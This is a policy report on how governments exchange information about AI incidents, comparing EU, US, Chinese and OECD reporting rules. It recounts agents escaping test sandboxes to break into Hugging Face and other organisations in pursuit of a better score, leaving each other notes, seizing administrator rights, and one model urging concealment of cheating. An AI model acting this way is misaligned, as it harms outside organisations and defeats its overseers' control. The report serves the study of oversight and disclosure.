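# International exchange of information on AI risks: the existing channels, research-stage risks and the gaps

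## What is exchanged, who holds it and who needs it

International exchange of information on artificial intelligence (AI) risks means that governments tell each other about serious harm from an AI system, or about a danger discovered before it hurt anyone. Governments have had such arrangements for disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents for decades. They are still working them out for AI, and the events of 2026 have made this more urgent. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the American companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, browsing sites or running code. In June, one of OpenAI's agents got into non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.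 According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, the company identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox.

A government might pass on reports of harm that has occurred, warnings of harm that could occur, or findings about what a model can do. One incident can produce all three. In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models, one of them unreleased, on ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI system carries out complex cyberattacks inside a closed environment. The models found a way onto the internet and, in pursuit of a better score, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in is harm that has occurred. The models got out through a flaw in software that fetches code packages, and that flaw may endanger anyone else who uses the software. The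 skill the models showed is a finding about capability, and it matters to people who defend networks unconnected to Hugging Face. OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing early, and Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes the company as wanting to help people "calibrate on what models are now capable of".

### The OECD definitions

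The closest thing to a shared vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions condensed below. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) bases the OECD's reporting form on the same wording for incidents and hazards. The first two examples come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 reports, and the last from The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

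| Term | Definition, condensed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | An event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to (a) injury to health, (b) disruption of critical infrastructure, (c) a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or (d) harm to property, communities or the environment | A facial recognition system causes the arrest of an innocent person |
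| Serious AI incident | An incident that leads to (a) a death or serious harm to health, (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, (c) a serious violation of those rights, or (d) serious harm to property, communities or the environment | An autonomous car kills a pedestrian |
| AI hazard | An event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident; near misses count | In training, an unreleased model gives an agent instructions to ignore its developer and conceal its cheating |

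Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, so two governments can disagree about whether the same event warrants a notification. They also note that small incidents can add up to a serious one, which a government will tend to miss if it judges each report separately.

Capability findings fit the scheme less well, because nothing has gone wrong when a model scores high on a hacking test. Perset and Aranda do count AI-related risks as hazards to the extent that they could lead to incidents, so a finding qualifies if someone can explain how the capability would plausibly cause harm. A government that waits for a clear "incident" or "hazard" before it tells anyone could keep such a finding to itself for a long time.

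Even the distinction between incident and hazard has been applied inconsistently. The OECD runs a monitor that labels news events automatically and carries a notice that its content does not represent official views. On 21 July the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) carried the label "incident", on the ground that the break-in had disrupted critical infrastructure. Ten days later the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) carried the label "hazard", on the ground that no harm had occurred, although its own summary lists breaches at Hugging Face and a second company, Modal. The "hazard" label looks wrong, because Perset and Aranda count financial and reputational harm to an organisation as harm to property. That category also fits a break-in at a software company much better than disruption of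 critical infrastructure does.

### What an outsider can see at each stage

The definitions cover development as well as use. This matters because an AI system can do harm, or show that it might, well before it is released to the public. In the explanatory report to its AI treaty, the Council of Europe (2024), a European human rights organisation, lists eight activities in the life of a system, from planning and design to retirement. These activities often repeat and need not happen in order. Four stages are enough for a notification: development and training, testing, internal use and public use. They differ mainly in how much people outside the company can see.

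Outsiders see almost nothing of a model's development and training, but harm can occur even then. Perset and Aranda give the example of a model whose training on proprietary information infringes copyright. The training episode in the table became public in September 2026 because OpenAI chose to release six accounts of misbehaviour by its models, the earliest from October 2025. The Standard reports that the company described the six as a first set of disclosures, not a full account of the cases it knew about.

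In testing, the developer or an outside laboratory measures what the model can do. Outsiders mostly learn of problems at this stage when a test affects someone else's computers. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself. Editors' notes to *インシデント 1604* (2026), the AI Incident Database's Japanese entry on the case, date the intrusion to about 11 July, Hugging Face's disclosure to 16 July and OpenAI's public attribution to its own models to 21 July. For those last five days, the public knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose it was. Google's Gemini model hacted three companies during an outside laboratory's test run, and Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The Straits Times notes that the United States and Britain have arrangements to evaluate models before release. Their testers therefore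 see the models earlier, while a government without such an arrangement has to wait until a test affects outside computers.

Internal use begins when a developer puts a model to work inside the company, before or without releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why the stakes can be higher here than with the public version. Companies often run "helpful-only" models in-house, which comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or launch training runs. There are no customers to complain and no independent researchers to probe the system. According to the paper, information therefore comes out only when the company decides to release it, although the paper's own comparison of laws records that California requires large developers to give the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Those summaries are confidential,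 and the law provides no independent way to verify them.

The developer may not know much about its internal models either. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) speculates that companies may assess internal models less systematically than released ones, and so discover a flaw only after something fails. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose these models' capabilities and usage, the safety measures around them and how the company governs them. A foreign government could use the same list to work out what to ask for.

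Public use is the stage that outsiders see best. Users report faults, researchers run their own tests, and journalists and competitors pay attention. Even so, The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports that experts at a closed meeting in December 2025 thought incidents come to light too late, mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Knowledge is also split between the developer, which understands the model, and the businesses that deploy it, which see its effects. Confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically stop them from seeing each other's data.

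### From event to action

Normally, the developer must first learn of an event and warn its home state. The home state then has to warn the affected state, which has to act on the warning. The home state is the state whose authorities have power over the developer, and an affected state is one in which the harm occurs or could occur. The warning arrives in time only if these steps together take less time than remains before the harm happens, spreads or happens again.

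The developer first has to notice the event and recognise its own system in it. This is hard because the danger and the damage often show up in different places. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may see its model helping someone with a weapon, or discover that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) have been stolen, and never see the harm that follows. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the victim saw the damage before OpenAI had publicly traced the cause. The Medicare breach went unidentified from June to August, and OpenAI found it only in a review of 50 petabytes of data that followed the Hugging Face affair.

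The developer then has to decide that the event is worth reporting, and report it before finishing its own investigation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told journalists that some recipients want a deep analysis first while others want to know "as soon as we know". For a warning, the second group seems clearly right, since a recipient can act on a rough first message and read the analysis later. Deciding which events to report matters just as much. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Standard relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. The company said the episode fell short of a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may be so, but it meant that an American company decided what Germany would hear about a German website.

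Next, someone in the home state has to understand the report, see that it concerns another country, and have the authority to share it. The Future Society doubts that regulators generally have both the expertise to interpret what developers disclose and the legal power to act on it. Gomez and colleagues propose a procedure for making this judgement. An official works through eight criteria, including whether containing the event requires international coordination and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that other jurisdictions share. The official then escalates the report, sends an alert, or discards the report. When nobody has yet been harmed, they would escalate if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the danger and the damage.

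The designers tried the procedure on ten cases and got five escalations, two alerts and three discards. One of the discards was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they list as a near miss. The designers picked the cases, so the results provide little evidence of how often such a procedure would fail in an office. But the results do suggest that warnings without a victim are easy to drop, even when someone has set out to catch them.

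The affected state needs a contact point, a named office that receives such messages and knows whom to alert at any hour. It also needs enough detail to find the system at risk. It can then fix a vulnerability in its own networks or warn its hospitals, but it cannot order a foreign company to stop a training run, which the company's home state can do if its law allows. The affected state may well have to send information back, describing damage that the developer cannot observe.

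Developers sometimes notify affected organisations directly, without going through governments. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian article relaying the BBC, reports that OpenAI notified "dozens" of organisations in several countries that its agents might have affected them, and left each to decide whether to go public. This is quick, and the owner of a system is usually the one who can fix it. But a university that receives such a message has no particular reason to forward it to its government. If five institutions in five countries each received one, they could all treat it as an isolated oddity because nobody had seen all five messages and recognised the pattern.

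### Home state and affected state

Frontier developers are based in very few countries, chiefly the United States and China, but their systems can reach any computer on the internet. Most states will therefore experience a serious AI incident as the affected state, with no authority over the company that caused it. The United States was the home state in both the Medicare breach and the wiki takeover. In the wiki takeover, the agents posted more than 18,000 messages on the site, according to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026).

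One country can be both the home state and the affected state. OpenAI's agents misused the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the Census Bureau and the Department of Education, among others. The home state then has a victim's reasons to investigate, which it lacks when the damage is abroad. With a hazard, there may be no particular affected state to notify. A model that has learned to break out of test environments could be a problem for any country with valuable computer systems, so the home state has to choose whom to tell.

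A large market can give a government some of the power over AI developers that their home state has. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including American companies that sell in Europe, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the office, although Fischer and Presta note that it remains unclear whether the Act required this. Singapore has a much smaller market, and a senior minister there said on 13 October that it and other countries had asked the major companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but set no deadline.

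### Duties, commitments and voluntary reports

OpenAI's promise to Singapore creates no legal duty. Legal duties come from statutes or treaties. California's SB 53, for instance, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A political commitment is a public promise, by governments or companies, that no court will enforce. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, among "political declarations" but describes the treaty's own obligations as legally binding. The White House Accord that six American companies signed in September 2026 is also a political commitment. A report is voluntary if no law or treaty requires it and there is no penalty for not sending it, even if the sender has made a political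 commitment to send it.

Binding rules for AI often cover less than voluntary ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats how far a risk has materialised and whether anyone enforces reporting as separate choices in the design of a reporting system. The EU and California laws that Gomez and colleagues examined link the two, because most of the triggers (the conditions that make an event reportable) require harm to have happened already. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the agent break-ins so far has clearly met California's definition. This leaves near misses and capability findings, where a warning could do the most good, largely to voluntary reporting. Some of the experts at The Future Society's meeting would keep roughly this division, with mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses, to avoid overwhelming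 regulators with reports of little value.

A statute that requires a developer to inform its home state does not by itself require that state to inform anyone abroad. Whether the state must do so depends on what the governments have agreed with each other.

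## How a government learns of harm from AI systems in use

A government can warn others only about events it knows of. The laws that require someone to report harm from AI differ in who must report, what triggers the duty, how soon the report is due and whether the authority that receives it must tell anyone else.

An invented case shows what these laws cover. A Californian company sells an AI agent that runs on the company's own frontier model. An insurer in Lisbon uses the agent to arrange medical appointments for its customers. When the agent finds no free slot at a Portuguese hospital, it gets past the booking system's login page and locks the database while trying to change it. The system is down for nine hours. The hospital cancels several hundred appointments and restores the data from a backup. Nobody is injured. The developer's legal representative in the EU is based in Ireland.

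| Law, and status in December 2026 | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Report due in the hospital case? | Telling other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73. Applies since 2 August 2026, but probably binds nobody before 2 December 2027 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred (for some systems, to the EU's AI Office) | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | No | National authorities must tell the European Commission. Non-EU states: may, under conditions |
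| EU AI Act, Article 55. Applies since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident, as above | "Without undue delay" | Probably not | No express duty; may, under conditions |
| EU Code of Practice. Voluntary, for the same providers | Signatories, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | As above, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | Probably, within 5 days | As for Article 55 |
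| EU NIS2 Directive. Applies through national laws | Operators of important services, including hospitals, to the national cybersecurity authority or response team | Incident that causes or could cause severe disruption of the service | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 | Yes, from the hospital | Must tell other affected member states where appropriate |
| California, SB 53. In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident, in most cases with death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | No duty; may tell the US federal government |
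| New York, RAISE Act. In force from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Close to California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | No known duty |
| China, cybersecurity incident reporting measures. In force since 1 November 2025 | Network operators in China, to sector regulators and police or to cyberspace offices | Cybersecurity incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | No, unless the hospital is in China and the outage is big enough | No duty |

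### High-risk systems in the EU

Articles 73 and 55 of the AI Act both use the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). The European Commission's *Article 3* gives it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms in the table. The list resembles the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, but the Act does not require reports of anything like what the OECD calls a hazard. If the agent had got into the booking system and stopped before touching the database, Article 73 would not have required a report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) calls the duty an early warning system, but a report can only warn of further harms after one has already happened.

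Under the draft, which is the most detailed reading of the definition, the Portuguese hospital's case does not qualify. The draft counts unexpected behaviour and temporary downtime as incidents or malfunctions. A booking system could well be critical infrastructure, which EU law defines as an asset or system necessary for an essential service. The disruption might also be serious, because the draft gives "disruption in social and economic activities" as an example. But it must also be irreversible, and the hospital had its data back the same day. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include patient data that nobody can reliably restore and equipment that takes years to replace.

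If the backup had been corrupted, the same act by the same agent could have met this part of the definition. Under the draft, a company that does not know after two days whether the damage is permanent should submit an initial report. This is sensible, since the developer knows nothing about the hospital's backups on the first morning. It also means an authority should expect some reports of incidents that turn out not to qualify.

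The case does not qualify under the other harms on the list either. The Act does not say that an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations must be serious, but the draft interprets it to require significant interference with rights on a large scale. A day of cancelled appointments probably does not meet that threshold. The draft assesses property damage by whether the damaged item can still serve its purpose, and suggests that the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

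Even permanent data loss would trigger Article 73 only if the agent were a high-risk system, a category that covers certain safety-related products and a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and law enforcement. The European Commission says in an FAQ that the rules for AI systems apply to agents, but that the duties for high-risk systems apply only to agents classified as high-risk. An agent that books appointments probably would not be classified that way.

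A more basic obstacle in December 2026 is that Article 73 imposes a duty on providers of high-risk systems when, on the most natural reading, no system legally has that status. The article began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date still listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, but one of the postponed sections contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

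A national authority would be unwise to count on receiving any Article 73 reports before December 2027, and reports about older systems may not come even then. The Omnibus exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, and gives those meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. The content of Article 73 is also due to be carried over into the rules for machinery by August 2028, to match the start of the high-risk rules. These provisions make it hard to argue that the legislators left Article 73 alone on purpose and that a company whose system will obviously be high-risk should already report.

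Once the reporting duty applies, the time limit runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the business that uses the system, here the insurer) becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, with the periods in the table as outer limits. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry into the causes. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a deployer who cannot reach the provider takes on the provider's obligations, including when the provider has not answered within 24 hours.

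If a high-risk system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. Deaths and injuries go through the reporting system for medical devices instead. A country's AI authority may therefore be unaware of a lethal fault in diagnostic software that the health regulator knows about.

### General-purpose models

For frontier developers, the most important EU duty today is in Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models (in the Act's term, models "with systemic risk"). Providers must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus did not delay it. Models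 already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply, so an agent built on one of them can still fall outside both reporting articles.

The Act requires these reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. Specific deadlines appear in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document of July 2025 that developers can sign to show how they comply. They run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days after that. The Omnibus notes that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law. Developers that have not signed must decide for themselves how soon they need to report.

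Unlike Article 3(49), the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. The hospital case fits this provision better than any other in the EU's AI rules, because the agent broke into someone's computer system and shut it down. A signatory should probably report it. But a developer could reply that the Act requires reports only of serious incidents, and that because nobody was hurt and the damage was reversible, failing to report this one broke a voluntary commitment but no law. That argument looks fairly strong on the Act's wording. The Commission's draft guidance does not settle the question, because it covers Article 73 and expressly excludes Article 55.

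Reporting is less risky for a developer than it might fear. The Commission has published a template for these reports and, as act legal notes, makes clear that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer that is unsure whether to report therefore has good reason to do so, but an authority cannot assume that it will.

### What cybersecurity law adds

Portugal's government is the most certain to hear about the booking system, and it would hear from the hospital. NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires operators of important services to report significant incidents, including those that could cause severe disruption but have not yet done so. The damage does not have to be permanent. With its bookings down for nine hours and several hundred appointments cancelled, the hospital would have to send a first warning within a day.

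The warning has to state whether the hospital suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could have effects across borders. It does not have to state whether an AI system was involved, and the hospital may not know. Its technicians would see what looks like an intrusion from an unfamiliar address. Portugal's cybersecurity authority would therefore have a prompt report of the damage and perhaps no idea of the cause, while a company in California had the agent's logs and no clear statutory duty to report them. Under the draft guidance, the provider of a high-risk system should also treat a disruption as a serious incident under the AI Act if it learns that an operator has reported the disruption under NIS2 and that its own system caused it. Here too the disruption has to be irreversible, so this would not help Portugal.

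China also relies on cybersecurity law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting in September 2025. The measures require those who build or run networks in China, or provide services through them, to report incidents that harm networks, data or the services that depend on them. The cause can be an attack, a software defect or a human error, so the measures need not mention AI agents to cover incidents that agents cause. Incidents must be reported if they are graded "relatively major" or higher, and the grade depends on factors such as how long an outage lasts, how many people it affects and how much money it costs.

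The deadlines are by far the shortest in the table. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to tell the sector's regulator and the police. Most other operators have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which must pass the most serious cases to Beijing within another hour. A hospital in Chengdu with the same outage might well have to report it within hours, but a report written that fast would rarely identify the model behind the intrusion and might wrongly attribute it to a human attacker. The measures also focus on harm to China. If a Chinese company's agent locked the database in Portugal, the company would probably have no duty to report it under these rules, because both the damaged network and the harm would be outside China.

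### California, New York and Washington

The Californian and New York laws apply to the developer itself, wherever its agent does the damage, but they cover only very grave events. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from unauthorised access to the model's weights and the other from the developer's loss of control of the model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The cancelled appointments are far less serious than any of these.

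The remaining kind, which needs no victim, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the agent had hidden its intrusion from the company's monitoring software, the company would have to decide whether the concealment met that standard. A single concealed break-in at a booking system might not meet it, though a pattern of them could. The decision would rest on evidence that only the developer has, so the Portuguese hospital could not contribute much to it.

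In urgent cases, California's AI safety law lets the developer report to a police or public safety agency of its choice that has jurisdiction. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* names the Office of Emergency Services as the recipient for both of the law's reporting deadlines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) is closer to the statute, since it refers to "appropriate authorities" for urgent cases. The most urgent reports may therefore never reach the office that collects the rest, and someone in another country who looks only there could miss them.

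The form has four items, according to Counsel Stack's reproduction of the codified law: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. None of them is the location of the harm, so an official in Sacramento may have to infer from the statement that another country is affected.

According to the summary of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, members of the public can use the same reporting mechanism as developers, and the quoted wording does not restrict this to Californians. The Portuguese hospital could presumably try to file a report itself if it found out whose agent had locked its database. Its report would have to fit the same narrow definition, and the office has no obligation to reply to a foreign hospital or its government.

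New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will shorten the wait for reports but change little about what triggers one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it adopts some of California's key definitions. The article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists triggers that match California's almost word for word, though the wiki is a mirror of Wikipedia and therefore a weak source for a legal text. IRMI gives the same four items for the report. Large developers covered by both states' laws will in practice plan for New York's deadline, which, as of December 2026, is a few weeks from taking effect.

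There appears to be no general federal duty to report AI incidents, though some federal rules cover AI in particular settings. Manufacturers of medical devices report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, and companies that test or operate self-driving cars report certain crashes to the road safety regulator. Under a 2022 statute, the federal cybersecurity agency must require critical infrastructure operators to report incidents within 72 hours, but this depends on a detailed rule that the agency had postponed into 2026. None of these rules would require a Californian company to report a locked database in Portugal. The federal government would learn of it if the company volunteered the information or if Portugal asked, and California could pass on a report only if it had received one.

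### Who must pass a report on

Most of these laws don't require the authority that receives a report to pass it on. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of that list does not include foreign governments, so a report would most naturally reach them through the federal government. The federal government may tell the affected country, but SB 53 does not require it to. A foreign embassy cannot get the report through California's public records law either, because these reports are exempt from it. The New York office will publish annual reports from 2028, according to the wiki article, which is far too late for a warning. The Chinese measures send information to higher levels of the Chinese state and create no duty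 to share it abroad.

The EU is the exception, because Article 73(11) obliges national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have taken action on it. The paragraph refers to the EU's general rules on product safety enforcement, under which these notices go through a rapid alert system that also reaches the other member states. If a high-risk system from a Spanish company killed a patient in Portugal, Portugal would have to notify the Commission immediately, and Spain should learn of the death through the alert system.

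The "widespread infringement" in the table is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms a collective interest, such as public health, in at least two member states other than the one where it originated, or in at least three at the same time. Such a breach shortens the reporting deadline to two days. The draft guidance requires that it also be a serious incident, so a breach that has spread across five countries without serious harm in any of them need not be reported under Article 73.

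The Omnibus has changed the reporting route for the largest AI companies. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems built on a model from the same company. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the office will also receive the serious incident reports. Because the office is part of the Commission, no national authority has to notify the Commission. Instead, the office must promptly send the relevant information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located.

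In the hospital case, if the agent had been high-risk and the data permanently lost, that state would have been Ireland. The new provision does not mention the state where the harm occurred. Portugal would have the hospital's own report under NIS2, and the AI Office would inform it of any plan to restrict or withdraw the agent on the Portuguese market. Otherwise, the office would decide whether to tell Portugal. This looks more like an oversight than a policy, since the Irish authority can do little for a hospital in Portugal. The office could fix this in practice by sending every notice to both states.

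None of these onward duties extends beyond the EU. The Commission and the member states may share confidential information with regulators elsewhere if they have suitable confidentiality arrangements with them, but Article 73 does not oblige them to. If the hospital were in Brazil, no authority would receive a report under Article 73, because reports go to the member state where the incident occurred. Article 55 has no such restriction, so a death in Brazil might still be reportable to the AI Office if the model is also on the EU market. The office could then choose whether to warn the Brazilian government. If the incident locked a database but injured no one, the Brazilian government would know only what the hospital told it.

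## How a government learns of risks from research, testing and internal use

Nearly every law compared above applies only after damage has occurred. In the hospital case, a database was locked and the hospital had good reason to report it. Research seldom causes such damage or gives anyone such a clear reason to report. It produces test scores, failed attempts and odd behaviour, and the people running the experiment may need weeks to work out whether any of it matters.

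In August 2026, OpenAI published an unusually full record of such a period in its technical report on the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a task that required files from the internet, which it could not access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Within a week, agents were leaving each other notes on that service. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission, and others had created a repository on Hugging Face using login credentials that strangers had exposed online. At about that time, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

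On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents' activity broke the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. By 11 July, the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

Probably no law obliged OpenAI to tell a government about any of this before 11 July. Nobody had been injured or suffered a measurable loss, and the most visible effect was an outage on OpenAI's own network. The company sent one report to an outsider in those weeks. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the package software, about the flaw OpenAI's agents had found. Security researchers have long reported flaws to whoever can fix them, but there is no settled custom of telling a government that a model has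 taken over part of its developer's network.

OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know at the time what the agents' notes meant, so a duty to report known dangers would have produced little information in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. That seems fair, though such signals are much easier to recognize in hindsight than among other alerts as they arrive.

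### The AI Act's research exclusions

The EU's AI Act excludes research in two places. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The Council of Europe's AI convention also has a limited exclusion for research.

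These provisions are now in dispute because of the attack on Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers say that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. OpenAI has a good factual argument for the exemption, because it describes the model chiefly responsible for the attack as a prototype that a few of its staff used for internal research and that it never meant to release. Article 2(6) fits such a model fairly well if "scientific" research includes a company's work on its next product.

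The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because OpenAI was already selling it. Agents using it ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Article 2(8) excludes only what happens before a model goes on the market, so if GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU by July, its part in the attack is not excluded. Article 55 applies to the model, and switching off the filters around it does not make it a different model, even if OpenAI argues that the test version was a different product because it ran with reduced safeguards.

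The Commission could also argue that the prototype is a version of a model already on the market, if it grew out of the same main pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models count a model's life from the start of that run and treat the company's later training as part of that life. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not settle whether the two came from the same run.

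Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 60, a provider testing a high-risk system this way submits a plan to the national authority, registers the test, normally obtains the consent of the people involved, and reports serious incidents under Article 73 as it would for a system on the market. The Act defines such a test as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their models inside a simulation, so the better reading is probably that a model's break-in at a real company falls outside this definition. The result is perverse, because a clinic that tries out triage software on consenting patients has to report a serious incident, while a developer whose model escapes by accident may not have to.

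The AI Office has still been able to ask questions, and it has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said on 14 October that it had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She named no companies. Constantin relays a Euronews report that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the office judged insufficient. A formal request can obtain far more than a first report would contain, but the office can send one only after it hears of an incident, and in these cases the requests came weeks or months after the incidents.

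### What the Code asks about models before release

Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice commit to more than the AI Act clearly requires. They must assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. They run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a given amount of training or at a new stage of development, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. They must normally give the AI Office a report on the model by then.

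That report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is the closest the EU's rules come to requiring disclosure of internal use, but the disclosure is due only at the end of the period when it would help most. A company that uses a model internally for eight months can wait until the week of the launch to describe that use. It doesn't have to report on a model it never launches, such as the Hugging Face prototype.

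The Code's commitment on serious incidents also covers the whole life of a model, so a signatory cannot dismiss an incident merely because it happened during a test. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a model is placed on the market. It is hard to see how a commitment to report incidents under Article 55 could require more of a company than the article itself does.

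OpenAI reported the wiki takeover to the EU, although no deadline in the Code obviously applied. Nothing was stolen, and no one has demonstrated measurable harm. As The Next Web notes, nobody has specified which obligation the report fell under. The report is welcome, but without a stated basis for it, officials cannot tell whether the next such event will also be reported.

### California's summaries and the deception trigger

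California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to submit summaries of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The requirement applies even if no harm has occurred and the company doesn't plan to release the model, so a summary could have included the Hugging Face prototype.

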